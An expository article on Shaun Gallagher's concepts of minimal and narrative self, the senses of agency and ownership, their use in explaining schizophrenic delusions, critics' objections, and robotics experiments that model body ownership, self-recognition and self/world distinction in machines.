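# Shaun Gallagher's minimal self and sense of agency, and their use for artificial agents

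## What Gallagher means by minimal self, narrative self, agency and ownership

Shaun Gallagher is a philosopher of embodied cognition, the study of how the body and its surroundings, along with the brain, shape thinking. He holds a chair at the University of Memphis, whose profile *Shaun Gallagher* lists embodiment, self and agency among his research areas. His terms for the self come from *Philosophical conceptions of the self* (2000), his review in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. Psychiatrists and neuroscientists have since used these terms, as have roboticists who want to say what an artificial self would need.

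By 2000, the literature contained too many concepts of self. William James had distinguished several in 1890, the psychologist Ulric Neisser proposed five more in 1988, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science counts roughly 26 in a single scholarly exchange at the end of the century. Gallagher kept only two, the minimal self and the narrative self. The minimal self is consciousness of oneself as an immediate subject of experience, without extension in time. The narrative self is a more or less coherent self with a past and a future, formed by the stories that we and others tell about us. Someone who wakes in a strange room and cannot yet recall where she is, or even her name, has temporarily lost access to her narrative self. She still has a minimal self because she is aware of the confusion as her own experience.

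Gallagher defines the minimal self by how a person experiences it. He thinks it almost certainly depends on a brain and on a body in an environment, but a person doesn't have to know that to have the experience. Consciousness is therefore part of the definition from the start. In the same paper, Gallagher discusses a robot by the engineer Jun Tani and notes that attributing a minimal self to a machine would mean dropping the requirement of a conscious subject.

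### The self in stories

Some philosophers think the narrative self is a useful fiction. In the eighteenth century, David Hume thought that imagination creates this fiction by stringing momentary impressions together. Dennett (1992), in *The Self as a Center of Narrative Gravity*, gave the idea a modern form by comparing the self to a center of gravity. A chair's center of gravity has a location but no mass or colour, and it can't be found by taking the chair apart, but physicists use it to predict when the chair will tip. For Dennett, a self is a similar abstraction around which people organise their interpretation of one human being, and looking for it in the brain is a category mistake.

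Dennett illustrates this with a machine that writes novels. It rolls around on wheels and prints the autobiography of a character named Gilbert. When someone hits the machine with a baseball bat, Gilbert is soon hit in the story. Dennett stipulates that the machine is not conscious. There is no self behind the writing, but readers can still follow Gilbert's life. In *Artifactual selves*, a later reply to a critic, Dennett (2016) added that a self of this kind is an abstraction, like the Equator, and not an illusion.

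The French philosopher Paul Ricoeur had a more substantial self in mind. On his account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Ricoeur* explains it, people understand their own lives much as they understand a character in a novel, through a plot that gathers ill-assorted events into one story. The story stays open to revision until it ends, and it always involves the stories of other people. Gallagher takes over that involvement with others and drops the single plot. His narrative self is the sum total of a person's narratives, contradictions included: what she says about herself, what others say about her, her life as a teacher, as a parent, as a spouse. It has no center. (His later pattern theory of self makes narrative one aspect of a self among several.)

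The case for this version is mostly psychological. People hesitate over moral choices and deceive themselves, and a single abstract point leaves little room for that. Dennett partly answers this by positing two centers when the stories about one body fall into two sets that do not cohere, as in reports of multiple personality. But his answer suits these extreme cases better than ordinary conflict. A teacher who cannot decide whether her pupils or her children come first is still one person, and Gallagher's model describes her more naturally.

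Both versions depend on memory. Gallagher cites a boy with brain damage from birth who had profound amnesia for the episodes of his life and no grasp of units of time. He could not give a story an order, a beginning or an end. Memory in turn depends on the minimal self, since an episode enters my story only if I register it as mine. Gallagher left open whether one self generates the other.

### Who is thinking?

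Gallagher approaches the minimal self through a feature of the word "I". Someone who says "I think it is raining" can be wrong about the rain but, it seems, not about who is thinking it. Philosophers call this immunity to error through misidentification. Ludwig Wittgenstein held that it would be nonsense to ask the speaker whether she was sure that she was the one thinking it.

Not every use of the word has this immunity. Suppose a man's brain gets no signals about the position of his arm, and an experimenter shows him a video of somebody else's arm moving to the left. He may say "I am moving my arm to the left" and be wrong about whose movement it is. The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker explained that the man identifies himself on evidence, which can mislead, whereas the woman uses no criterion to pick herself out and so cannot misidentify herself. Her access to herself is pre-reflective, meaning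 that it is part of the experience before she thinks about herself.

In *The Ownership of Thoughts*, Campbell (2002) treats why the immunity holds as a puzzle, and in earlier work he had suggested that schizophrenia might be an exception. Some patients report that other people put thoughts into their minds. One of them, whom Gallagher quotes from the neuropsychologist Chris Frith, had the thought "Kill God" and explained, "They come from this chap, Chris. They're his thoughts." She is thinking the thought but names someone else as its thinker, which looks like the mistake that the immunity is supposed to rule out.

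Gallagher does not decide whether the case is a true counterexample. He suggests that if researchers can find the mechanism that fails in this patient, they will have a good candidate for the mechanism that normally keeps people from making such errors. The principle can also be defended, because the patient never doubts that the thought is occurring in her own mind, and this is what she complains about. She is mistaken about where it came from. Describing this clearly requires two terms where ordinary speech has one.

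### Agency and ownership

The sense of agency is the sense that I am the one causing or generating an action or thought. The sense of ownership is the sense that I am the one undergoing an experience or movement, whether or not I caused it.

In ordinary voluntary action, such as reaching for a cup, the sense of ownership and the sense of agency occur together and cannot be told apart. Gallagher suspects that this is why people tend to equate owning an action with being its author. In involuntary movement, a person has ownership without agency. If someone pushes me from behind, I feel the lurch forward as my movement, but I did not start it. The same is true of a patient whose arm a physician lifts during an examination.

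Ownership in this sense covers both thoughts and movements, so it is broader than body ownership, the sense that this body or limb is mine, which is the notion most common in robotics. The senses of agency and ownership also both differ from judgments. In *Agency and Anxiety*, Gallagher and Trigg (2016) distinguish the experience of doing something from the judgment a person makes when asked afterwards whether she did it. The judgment may simply report the experience, or it may draw on other things, such as whether the act fits her picture of herself.

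### The two comparators

Gallagher turned for a mechanism to Frith, who had adapted an idea from the study of motor control. An image slides across the retina in the same way whether the eyes move or the world moves, so the brain cannot tell which has happened from the retinal signal alone. It can tell if it keeps a copy of the command it sent to the eye muscles. This copy, called the efference copy, is available before any sensory feedback from the movement.

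In Gallagher's version of the model, a person reaching for a cup first forms an intention, which fixes an intended state of the arm. The motor system then issues a command, and an efference copy of it goes to a forward model, which predicts where the command will take the arm. A forward comparator checks the copy against the intention, and a match gives the sense of agency. This check happens before feedback arrives, so the system can correct a bad command early. Once the arm moves, signals come back from the joints, muscles, skin and eyes, and a feedback comparator checks them against the intention. According to the caption of Gallagher's diagram, a match there gives the sense of ownership.

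Timing is the best evidence for the first half of this. Blakemore, Wolpert and Frith (2002), in *Abnormalities in the awareness of action*, cite Benjamin Libet's finding that people become aware of starting a movement about 80 milliseconds before it begins. The movement has not yet produced any feedback, so the awareness must come from something earlier. This does not show that a match produces it. Blakemore and colleagues conclude that people are unaware of the results of both comparisons as long as they reach their goal. In one experiment, subjects drew what looked on a screen like a straight line. Because the screen gave false feedback, their hands had to veer well off a straight path, but they did not notice. If the sense of agency does come from a match, it is a faint background feeling that a person may have little occasion to notice until it is absent.

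Three cases show how the model works.

| Case | Intention | Forward comparator | Sensory feedback | Agency | Ownership |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary reach for a cup | Present | Match | Arrives and matches the intention | Yes | Yes |
| Someone else pushes the arm | None | Nothing to compare | Arrives, with no intention to match | No | Yes |
| Voluntary movement with a failed efference copy | Present | No match | Arrives and matches the intention | No | Yes |

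Gallagher's view of the pushed arm conflicts with the caption of his diagram, which attributes ownership to a match between feedback and intention. A person whose arm somebody else pushes has no intention for the feedback to match, but Gallagher says explicitly that she has ownership of the movement. Ownership therefore cannot require that match. He does not discuss this difficulty, but he gives a better answer in the body of the paper, where he traces ownership to a self-awareness "built into movement and perception" and describes it as resting on actual sensory feedback.

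Proprioception, the sensing of one's own body's position and movement from within, provides information about only one body. Nobody feels another person's elbow bend in that way. This information can therefore give a sense of ownership whether or not the person intended the movement. Gallagher and Trigg gave a similar explanation in 2016, saying that ownership survives in involuntary movement because the incoming signals are present, even though the outgoing ones are missing. On this account, the feedback comparator only checks whether the movement went to plan. The senses of agency and ownership are also less alike than the diagram suggests, since agency depends on a comparison and ownership on a source of information.

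Later versions of the model do not restore the symmetry. In Blakemore and colleagues' version, the second comparator checks feedback against the *predicted* sensations instead of the intention, which lets the brain damp down sensations caused by the body's own movements. Lukitsch (2025), in *An integral forward model of agency experience in thought and action*, reports that more recent accounts place the sense of agency at this later comparison. When someone's arm is pushed, there is no prediction either, and the unpredicted feedback marks the movement as having an outside cause, which bears on agency but not on ownership.

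### Schizophrenia and the missing copy

The last row of the table gives Frith's account of delusions of control. One patient said, "My fingers pick up the pen, but I don't control them." Such patients intend to pick up the pen and do pick it up. On Frith's account, the forward monitoring fails while feedback still arrives as usual, so an active movement feels like a passive one.

A fair amount of evidence supports Gallagher. Frith (2005), in *The neural basis of hallucinations and delusions*, reports that most people feel their own touch as weaker than the same touch from someone else, while patients with delusions of control rate the two as equally intense. These patients also make very few of the rapid corrections that depend on catching an error before feedback arrives. But they still tighten their grip in advance when they pick up an object, as other people do, which requires a working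 forward model. When an experimenter distorted the visual feedback as they drew circles, they compensated automatically but were poor at noticing the distortion. The defect seems to lie more in awareness of action than in control of it. This fits an account of the *sense* of agency, but it also means that the delusions cannot be explained simply as a failure of the forward model.

A missing sense of agency also does not explain why the patient blames somebody else. Gallagher raised this problem himself in 2000, noting that a tune that pops into one's head also comes without a sense of agency, yet nobody concludes that another person put it there. Frith's neurological cases support the objection. People with an anarchic hand, which grabs doorknobs or scribbles against their wishes, typically say that something is wrong with the hand, not that an alien force is moving it. Patients with damage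 to the parietal lobe can lose the ability to predict their own movements and still have no delusions of control.

Frith therefore added a second factor, an unusually strong impression that *someone* performed the action. People judge a button press and the tone it causes to be closer together in time than they really are. The effect also appears when they watch another person press the button, but not when a mechanical device does it. In preliminary results, patients with schizophrenia showed an exaggerated form of the effect. A patient who has this strong impression but doesn't feel that they acted might well conclude that someone else did. The idea is attractive, but the evidence for it is thin.

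Inserted thoughts are even harder to explain. Frith treated thinking as a kind of action, with its own intention, efference copy and comparators. Gallagher diagrammed this scheme in his 2000 paper but questioned whether it was adequate. In *Neurocognitive models of schizophrenia* (2004), he argued that comparators cannot explain thought insertion, even if they explain delusions of control.

Lukitsch reviews the objections that led most of the field to the same conclusion. Limbs need predictive control because the outside world can interfere with their movements, but it interferes far less with thoughts. Predicting that I will think something is also, arguably, already thinking it, so a conscious comparison would present every thought twice. An unconscious comparison would avoid this, but critics answer that it would be redundant, because people can keep their thoughts on track by attending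 to them. Lukitsch hopes to revive a single account for thought and movement. In his version, agency comes from overcoming prediction errors (differences between predicted and actual input) during an activity, and a single successful match is not enough. If the revival fails, Gallagher's definition still applies to thoughts, because he defined agency by what it is like to generate one, but a mechanism would be missing.

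## Disputes over the distinction and Gallagher's later revisions

Gallagher's case for separating agency from ownership depends on situations where a person has ownership without agency, such as being pushed from behind. In *Reconstructing the minimal self*, the philosophers de Haan and de Bruin (2009) reexamined such situations and found some agency in most of them. They concluded that agency and ownership come in degrees and affect each other, and that Gallagher was wrong to treat them as separable kinds of experience.

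A person who gets pushed starts to act almost at once, shifting her weight or turning as she falls, and she has a sense of agency for these actions. A cyclist caught by a gust of wind may even feel her agency more strongly than before, because she manages to stay upright. One could reply that the person lacks a sense of agency only in the first part of the movement, before she reacts. De Haan and de Bruin doubt that anyone can say which muscle contractions belong to that first part and which to the reaction. They draw on John Dewey, who complained in 1896 that psychologists were cutting one continuous activity into a stimulus and a response.

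Gallagher (2016) sticks with this reply in *Agency and Ownership in the Case of Thought Insertion*, a summary of his views, where he says that when shoved he lacks agency only for "that initial movement". This seems to be enough for his purpose, because although the boundary between being moved and moving may be blurred, the shove still comes before the person can do anything about it.

More passive cases are harder for Gallagher to explain. Suppose someone seizes a woman's hand and hits a third person with it. She has no sense of agency for the blow, but she would also deny that the blow was her movement, even though she felt her arm swing. De Haan and de Bruin therefore divide ownership in two. Weak ownership is feeling the movement from the inside. Strong ownership adds a feeling of "mineness", of being at one with the movement. The woman lacks both this feeling and a sense of agency.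 The table gives de Haan and de Bruin's verdicts.

| Case | Sense of ownership | Sense of agency |
|---|---|---|
| Push from behind | Strong | Present in regaining balance |
| Hand that someone else uses to hit | Weak | Only for resisting |
| Massage | Weak | Present in tensing up or giving in |
| Knee-jerk reflex | Weak | Absent |
| Tune that pops into one's head | Present | Present |
| Inserted thought | Absent | Absent |

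Only the reflex gives Gallagher a case of ownership with no agency at all, and the ownership there is weak. Clinical evidence also suggests that agency and ownership tend to fail together. De Haan and de Bruin cite a 2008 study of patients who were paralysed on one side and unaware of it, 92% of whom also had a disturbed sense that the limb was theirs. By contrast, Gallagher and Trigg cite a 2010 brain-imaging study that found separate activations for agency and ownership, though they also mention behavioural evidence that the two are closely related.

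None of this shows that agency and ownership are the same thing. Two things can vary together and still be distinct, as temperature and pressure do when gas is heated in a sealed tank. De Haan and de Bruin themselves ask whether strong ownership is just agency. They reply that equating the two would read Gallagher's distinction back into the experience. But they also expect the amount of agency to be one of the main influences on how strongly mineness is felt, so it is hard to see how anyone would tell strong ownership and agency apart.

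Gallagher has since moved some way towards them. In *Self-defense*, Gallagher (2017) writes that agency and ownership are "experientially indistinct" in most cases, and that losing proprioception can diminish both. He also finds some agency in being touched. When someone touches my hand, I could immediately use that hand to touch back, and he thinks this possibility is part of how the hand feels like mine. He still needs the distinction for cases where one sense fails more than the other.

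### Feeling and judging

Gallagher's larger revision concerns the sense of agency. In *Multiple aspects in the sense of agency* (2012), he argued that this experience is ambiguous and that models at the time did not account for this. His later work builds on how the pre-reflective senses of agency and ownership differ from the judgments a person makes afterwards.

The philosophers George Graham and G. Lynn Stephens think the judgment comes first. In their view, a person has a sense of having authored an action or thought because it fits her picture of herself. Gallagher objects that she would then discover what she had done only afterward, by inferring it from evidence such as the feeling of her limbs. He thinks she normally has some awareness of acting while she acts.

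The philosopher Thor Grünbaum doubts that there is a separate experience of agency for people to report. His doubts bear on a 1997 experiment in which Daprati and colleagues had people move a hand while watching a screen that showed either their own hand or someone else's. People took the other hand for their own in about 30% of cases. Patients with schizophrenia who had a history of delusions of control or hallucinations made errors in 50 to 77%. Grünbaum points out that everyone was moving a hand on every trial. If a comparator in the motor system produced the sense of agency, that sense should have been the same throughout, so people must have been answering from what they saw on the screen.

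Gallagher and Trigg reply that watching what one's action achieves is part of the sense of agency. They list four contributors: forming an intention beforehand, perceiving the effects of the action, controlling the movement, and judging the action afterwards. Someone who has planned for a week to buy a car feels more in control at the dealership than someone who stopped because she spotted a red Mustang. Other people and institutions also affect the sense of agency, and they say slavery and apartheid could make people feel they had no control over their own lives.

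This reply saves the sense of agency from Grünbaum's argument, but it makes the concept harder to test. If four or more things contribute to one feeling, an experimenter can't tell which of them a subject is relying on when she says "that was my action." Grünbaum's simpler explanation, that she is only reporting what she sees, also remains possible.

### Thoughts that seem to be someone else's

Gallagher doubted that a missing sense of agency could explain thought insertion by itself, because a tune can pop into one's head without that sense and still not seem inserted. De Haan and de Bruin think the tune does come with a sense of agency. They quote Gallagher's later remark that unbidden thoughts still seem to be "generated within my own cognitive experience". If the sense of agency is the sense of being a thought's source, then a person has it for the tune but not for an inserted thought.

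Gallagher could insist that agency requires *willing* the thought, but then hardly any thinking would qualify. A person may try to remember a name, but its coming to mind is not something she does. De Haan and de Bruin seem to be right about this. Their view explains why the tune and the inserted thought feel different, but not why the patient says somebody else is the author of the inserted thought.

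Gallagher later answered that the experience gains something as well as losing something. Gallagher and Trigg suggest that the brain may fail to integrate signals from the body, eyes and ears with copies of its own commands, or that the mechanisms for telling self from non-self may break down. Either fault could make a thought feel alien before the patient reflects on it. They also discuss the psychologist Louis Sass's idea that patients become too aware of processes that normally stay in the background, much as your hand starts to look strange if you stare at it long enough.

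These are candidate mechanisms, not yet an explanation. They also do not easily explain why only some thoughts feel alien. One patient reported thinking that the garden looked nice, but also that the thoughts of Eamonn Andrews, a television presenter, were coming into the patient's mind. A general fault in self-monitoring should have affected the thought about the garden too. Gallagher and Trigg acknowledge this problem and suggest that the answer may depend partly on the patient's physical and social surroundings.

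Other philosophers reject Gallagher's claim that such patients keep a sense of ownership. He had argued that they do because they complain of thoughts in their *own* minds. De Haan and de Bruin reply that this changes the subject from the thought to the mind. They argue that the patient keeps both ownership of his mind and agency over it, but has neither for the inserted thought. Some patients in a first episode say they know a strange experience cannot be real, but that it feels real anyway. A patient who admits that a thought must be his may therefore be reporting an inference rather than a feeling.

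Lisa Bortolotti and Matthew Broome also locate the problem in ownership, which they say requires a person to acknowledge a thought as her own, through introspection or by having reasons for it. In *Relations Between Agency and Ownership in the Case of Schizophrenic Thought Insertion*, Gallagher (2015) replied that this more demanding kind of ownership depends on agency, so the problem still starts with agency. On his account, the patient disowns the thought because it already feels alien. But a year later he and Trigg allowed that the alien feeling might either result from a change in the sense of agency or cause it. If it can be the cause, the problem may not start with agency.

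*Thought Insertion Clarified*, a paper from 2015, rejects the whole framing. It argues that patients experience the *content* of a thought as alien, almost as if they were perceiving it, and not the episode of thinking. Alexandre Billon similarly compares an inserted thought to a sentence that one reads or hears. Gallagher and Trigg reply that patients would then lack precisely the sense of having generated the thought. That is true, but this lack does not by itself explain thought insertion, because newspaper readers also have no sense of having generated the sentences they read, yet do not feel that those sentences were inserted into their minds.

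### Is there a minimal self at all?

Lilian Alweiss rejected the minimal self in a 2022 paper, *Self-consciousness without an "I"*. She was arguing against Dan Zahavi, a Danish philosopher who has defended the idea at length and written about it with Gallagher. In *The Who and the How of Experience*, Krueger draws on Buddhist philosophy to argue against an enduring self, but he accepts that each experience has a first-personal character and that this is more basic than narrative. A patient named David, whose memory reached back only about 45 seconds, could not put together a story of his life, but he had preferences, acted with a purpose and was aware of his experiences as his own.

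Krueger denies that this first-personal character requires a lasting subject to whom the experiences belong. He draws on Dharmakīrti, a seventh-century Indian Buddhist who argued that a conscious mental state must include awareness of itself. If a state became conscious only when a second state was directed at it, the second would need a third to make it conscious, and so on without end. Some philosophers escape this regress by saying that the second state can be unconscious. For Dharmakīrti, self-awareness is a feature of the stream of experience, and people mistakenly infer a permanent owner behind the stream. Krueger concludes that Zahavi should speak at best of "transient minimal phenomenal selves".

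Gallagher could accept most of this, because he never claimed that the minimal self persists over time. But the argument counts against his and Zahavi's stronger 2008 description of the self as an "invariant dimension" of changing experiences.

Other critics say they cannot find mineness in experience. Barry Dainton argues that if we subtracted every sensation, thought, mood and memory, nothing would be left that could be a feeling of mineness. José Luis Bermúdez accepts that people feel their bodies move and judge those bodies to be theirs, but he finds no further feeling of ownership. Gallagher replies that he never claimed there was a further feeling. On his view, mineness is part of feeling one's arm move, just as location is part of feeling a pain. This meets the objection but narrows the dispute, since both sides now accept the same bodily sensations and disagree about whether having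 them counts as a form of self-consciousness.

A third group, Michele Di Francesco and colleagues, offer counterexamples in which people seem to lose themselves completely, such as meditative trance and top-level sport. Gallagher says that a meditator could not report the trance unless she had registered it as hers at the time. But she could work out afterwards that it must have been hers. His reply is stronger for sport, dance and music, where he can cite studies in which skilled performers retain some self-awareness. He also points to newborns, who turn towards someone else's hand on their cheek but not towards their own. This shows that newborns can tell the two touches apart, but his critics can say that this ability is unconscious.

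Gallagher is also less committed than Zahavi to the view that an experience must include some self-awareness to be conscious. He says that if mineness is missing in some disorders, then it is a feature of ordinary experience but not of all experience.

### The self as a pattern

In *A Pattern Theory of Self*, Gallagher (2013) replaced his two-part division of the self with the proposal that a self is a pattern of many features. He listed eight kinds of feature but did not claim that the list was complete.

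| Aspect | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Minimal embodied | Telling oneself apart from everything else; perceiving space from where one's body is |
| Minimal experiential | Pre-reflective experience of that difference, with the senses of ownership and agency |
| Affective | Temperament, mood and bodily feeling |
| Intersubjective | Responding to other people; awareness of oneself as others see one |
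| Psychological and cognitive | Memory, personality and a concept of oneself |
| Narrative | The stories through which people interpret themselves |
| Extended | Belongings, technologies and institutions with which a person identifies |
| Situated | Family, upbringing and culture |

Gallagher modelled this account of the self on a theory of emotion. Fear may involve a racing heart, an urge to flee, a facial expression and a conscious feeling, but an episode can lack one of these and still be fear. In that theory, a feature is constitutive if it belongs to at least one set of features that is sufficient for the emotion but would not be if any member were removed. If the only such sets for a self were a, b and c, and b, d and e, all five features would be constitutive, but only b would be necessary.

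Gallagher's later pattern theory divides the minimal self into an embodied aspect, which he describes without mentioning consciousness, and an experiential aspect, which a system has only to the extent that it can be conscious. Neither is a self on its own, because the theory requires a self to have more than one aspect. In 2000, Gallagher treated the minimal self as what remains when everything inessential is removed. Under the pattern theory, a patient who loses the sense of agency, or most of her memory, can still be a self if enough of the other aspects remain. Agency also involves several aspects, since it depends on motor control, deliberation and social norms.

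The theory organises disagreements better than it settles them. Gallagher presents it mainly as a framework for building more specific theories, some of which may treat certain aspects as necessary. He leaves open how many aspects are enough, but excludes single-aspect selves by definition, so Zahavi could reject the definition. Gallagher had agreed in 2012 that a first-person perspective is necessary for selfhood, and a specific pattern theory could keep that requirement. He developed the approach at book length in *The Self and Its Disorders* (2024).

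### Bodily awareness and sentience

Gallagher's recent work ties the experiential aspect more closely to the body. Gallagher (2023) starts from a thought experiment by the eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna, in which a man comes into existence fully grown and floating in the air, with nothing to see or hear and his limbs spread so they do not touch. Avicenna thought that this man would be aware of himself without being aware of any body. Gallagher uses the case to clarify the minimal self, which he equates with a basic pre-reflective self-consciousness that *includes* bodily awareness. He relates it to sentience, which the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey defines as what sensations feel like to the subject who responds to them.

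Avicenna used the flying man to argue that a self could be aware without a body. In *Phenomenology and interoception*, Gallagher (2024) argues that it is very hard to remove interoception, the sensing of the body's internal state, such as hunger or a heartbeat. The flying man may therefore still sense his body from the inside. One can ask whether self-awareness would survive the loss of interoception too, but Gallagher thinks this question abstracts too far from the body and surroundings that experience normally involves. His objections weaken Avicenna's argument but do not prove that a bodiless self is impossible.

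In *Minimal self-sentience*, Baggio and Gallagher (2026) extend the minimal self to other animals. They describe sentience as an automatic bodily responsiveness that feels good or bad. Through it, an organism experiences its own interactions with its environment before any reflection. Humphrey, by contrast, thinks sentience requires a fairly advanced nervous system, because it arises only once feedback from sensing and moving has become private to the brain and forms loops there. Baggio and Gallagher object that he treats proprioception as having no felt quality, despite substantial evidence to the contrary.

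Baggio and Gallagher are closer to the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who bases selfhood on the brain's predictions about the body's state and its efforts to keep that state stable. But they think his account relies too heavily on a hierarchy in the brain. Their alternative is enactive, meaning that it explains experience through the continuous interaction of brain, body and environment. They take the phrase "warmth and intimacy" from William James to describe how an animal's own bodily states feel to it. Humphrey could still accept that a simple animal responds to its surroundings in all these ways and deny that it feels anything, because their definition of sentience already includes the feeling.

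## How roboticists have built ownership and agency into machines

In 2000, Gallagher discussed a camera-steered mobile robot that Jun Tani had described in 1998. One process carried information up from the sensors, while another sent down predictions of what the sensors would register next. The robot ran smoothly as long as the two roughly agreed. When they conflicted, it had to take its own state into account to resolve the conflict, including how familiar it was with its surroundings. Tani considered this the robotic equivalent of self-consciousness. *Philosophical conceptions of the self* describes a self that arises in the robot when prediction and input conflict and disappears when they agree again.

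Tani adapted this short-lived self from the philosopher Galen Strawson, for whom a self lasts only as long as one unbroken stretch of experience. Strawson's self is a conscious subject that doesn't need a body, whereas Tani's arises only from a body's interaction with its environment.

Tani's proposal reverses the comparator model, in which a match gives the sense of agency. His robot would have no self while everything ran smoothly. The two views are easier to reconcile if a conflict makes an agent notice a self it already has. Tani later moved in this direction. Manneschi, Jimenez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaffolded acquisition of a robot self–world distinction in a layered architecture model* that Tani and a colleague, White, came to think that an implicit self is present while the robot predicts correctly, and that a breakdown brings the distinction between self and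 world into consciousness.

Gallagher raised a different concern, that Tani's robot detects a conflict only after sensory input arrives, whereas the forward comparator checks a command before there is any feedback. He left open how far feedback alone could give a robot the minimal self-reference that a self requires. Later roboticists added forward models, but they mostly use them to interpret feedback after it arrives.

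### Two engineering questions

*Prerequisites for an Artificial Self* (Hafner, Loviken and colleagues, 2020) reviews what a machine would need to have a self. The machine has to explore, ideally with an artificial curiosity that steers it towards whatever it is learning fastest. It also has to build a representation of its body from touch, vision and joint readings, and predict the sensory results of its own movements.

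Hafner and colleagues propose prediction error as a measure of a robot's sense of agency and body ownership. As a first approximation, the lower the robot's error in predicting the results of its own actions, the stronger that sense is. They use the term "self-manifold" for the region of sensations and movements that belongs to the robot by this test, and its boundary can shift as the body grows or acquires skills. They also review a two-wheeled robot that learned to predict the noise of its own motors. It could tell which motor pattern it was running by checking which prediction best fitted the sound, and its prediction error rose when it drove over a ramp.

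A robot can't identify its body by low prediction error alone. If it faces a blank wall, it can predict its view almost perfectly however it moves its arms, but the wall is not part of its body. The sensory input also has to change when the robot's commands change. In *Building a robotic self*, Butz, Hafner and Lanillos (2026) therefore want a robot to establish what its body causes as well as predict what it will sense. They reduce the minimal self to two questions, "is this my body?" and "did I do it?" The resulting functional minimal self is the set of mechanisms that distinguish the robot's own body and actions from the rest of the world, with no claim that the robot experiences anything.

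### The rubber hand

Researchers usually study the sense of body ownership with the rubber hand illusion. An experimenter hides a person's hand, places a rubber hand in view and strokes both with brushes at the same time. Many people start to feel that the rubber hand is theirs. When asked to point to their real hand, they also tend to point too close to the rubber one, an error called proprioceptive drift.

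Butz and colleagues explain the drift as a compromise between the senses. The brain, or the robot's software, keeps an estimate of where the hand is, predicts from it what each sense should register, and adjusts the estimate to reduce the prediction errors. It weights each error by the precision of that sense, which is one divided by its variance (a measure of how noisy it is).

Suppose proprioception puts a hand at 0 cm and vision puts it at 10 cm, with variances of 4 and 1. The precisions are then 1/4 and 1, and the best estimate is

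(1/4 × 0 + 1 × 10) ÷ (1/4 + 1) = 8 cm.

At 8 cm the two pulls balance, because proprioception is off by 8 cm with a weight of 1/4 and vision is off by 2 cm with a weight of 1. If the variances change places, the estimate becomes

(1 × 0 + 1/4 × 10) ÷ (1 + 1/4) = 2 cm.

People's vision is usually more precise than their proprioception, while the reverse is usually true of robots, so a fake hand should shift a robot's estimate of its hand position less than it shifts a person's.

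Hinz, Lanillos and colleagues (2018), in *Drifting perceptual patterns suggest prediction errors fusion rather than hypothesis selection*, tested the rubber-hand illusion on a robot arm with 117 skin sensors, after adding noise to its joint readings. They covered the arm, then touched it and a fake arm at the same time. The robot's estimate of its hand position, which had been accurate, drifted towards the fake hand. They also tested 20 people, with the rubber hand between 15 and 40 cm from the real one. People's average drift was 13 to 15 mm at distances up to 25 cm, and 4 to 8 mm beyond that, which was not reliably different from zero. The robot's drift decreased with distance in a similar way.

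This resemblance is weaker evidence than it looks because the fading with distance was partly built in. Hinz and colleagues had used the human data to tune how close in space and time the touches had to be for the robot to combine them. A better test would be whether people also show the large drift that the robot showed at 10 cm, a distance too short for their human set-up.

They also conclude that the brain merges the conflicting signals instead of deciding whether the touches have one cause or two. The average drift can't distinguish between these explanations, because it would also fall in between if some participants accepted the rubber hand and others rejected it.

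The human results also cast doubt on drift as a sign of ownership. Participants' questionnaire scores indicated some illusion at every distance, including those with no reliable drift, and the scores did not correlate with drift. On a scale from −100 to 100, the average response to "I felt as if the rubber hand were my hand" was about −5. Participants agreed more that the two hands seemed closer together. The robot therefore reproduces an error about where a hand is, which may have little to do with feeling that the hand is one's own.

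### Recognising oneself in a mirror

In the mirror test, an experimenter secretly marks a subject's face and watches whether the subject touches the mark after seeing the reflection. Infants pass at around 20 months. Hoffmann, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Robot in the mirror*, point out that a subject could recognise the reflection by its looks or because it moves when she does. They relate this to whether passing requires body ownership, agency or both.

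In *Robot self/other distinction*, Lanillos, Pages and Cheng (2020) used movement alone to get a one-armed robot to recognize itself in a mirror. The robot had already learned what visual motion goes with moving its hand left or right, but it had no experience of mirrors. It waved at irregular intervals in front of one and tried to predict where the reflected hand would appear. Its predictions were poor at first but improved after about ten seconds of learning, and it then began to accumulate evidence that it was looking at itself. Its estimate of that probability rose with each accurate prediction and fell with each surprise. The robot identified itself in all 100 trials, ten at each of ten positions. It also correctly classified a similar robot making the same movements at different moments, and a person trying to copy it, as something other than itself.

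Lanillos and colleagues acknowledge that a perfectly synchronised double would defeat this method, but answer that people also feel agency over an arm that moves exactly in step with their commands. The experiment by Daprati and colleagues supports them, since participants sometimes mistook someone else's moving hand for their own.

Lanillos and colleagues call their design a double comparator. One part uses prediction errors to correct the robot's estimate of its body. The other accumulates evidence over time, including whether movements and commands occur together, to determine who is moving. The robot learned how its arm looks in a mirror, but the researchers programmed the part that determines whose arm it is.

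Hoffmann and colleagues used appearance instead. They trained a neural network to reconstruct the face of a small humanoid robot called Nao. When they put a mark on the face, the network could not reconstruct that spot, and the large error there made the robot reach for it, a movement it had already learned. The method worked on two versions of Nao with very different faces.

A robot that touches the mark does what a chimpanzee does, but the touch does not prove that it recognizes itself. Hoffmann and colleagues say that an animal should not pass if it sees a stranger with a mark and then checks its own forehead, yet its reach would look the same as that of an animal that recognizes itself. The waving robot has better evidence that the reflection is its own, but it cannot find a mark.

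### Learning where the body ends

Lanillos and colleagues' robot tracked only the largest moving patch in its view. Manneschi and colleagues set the harder task of dividing a whole image into self and world without pixel labels. They simulated a humanoid with 23 joints, lying on its back like a baby in a cot, with a camera in its head and a rotating mobile of coloured boxes above it. Each hand moved to one random target after another. Roboticists call this motor babbling, after the way young infants wave their arms.

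The lower of the model's two layers learns correlations between vision and proprioception. It compresses its input into two codes, one for the self and one for the world. The self code must be enough to reconstruct the joint readings and part of the image, while the world code only has to reconstruct the rest of the image. The arms end up in the self code because their appearance, unlike the mobile's, depends on the robot's joints. If both codes were trained from the start, the world code would encode the whole image, because compressing an image is easier than relating it to joint readings. Manneschi and colleagues therefore switched the world code off for the first 10,000 rounds of training.

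Once the correlation layer was trained, Manneschi and colleagues froze it and trained a predictive layer on top. This layer takes the current self code and the planned hand movements, and calculates how fast the code will change. Adding up the changes gives a future state of the body, which the lower layer converts back into joint readings and an image. They scored the images against the simulator's record of which pixels belonged to the robot. Accuracy was still close to 90% 100 steps ahead, although the predicted joint readings began to fall short of the real ones after about 20 steps.

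They then changed the training to see what these results depended on.

| Training | Separating self from world | Predicting future joint readings |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation layer first, then predictive layer | Good | Good |
| No head start for the self code | Poor | Adequate |
| Both layers learn at the same time | Good, but weaker from vision alone | Good |
| Prediction errors adjust both layers | Best | Best |
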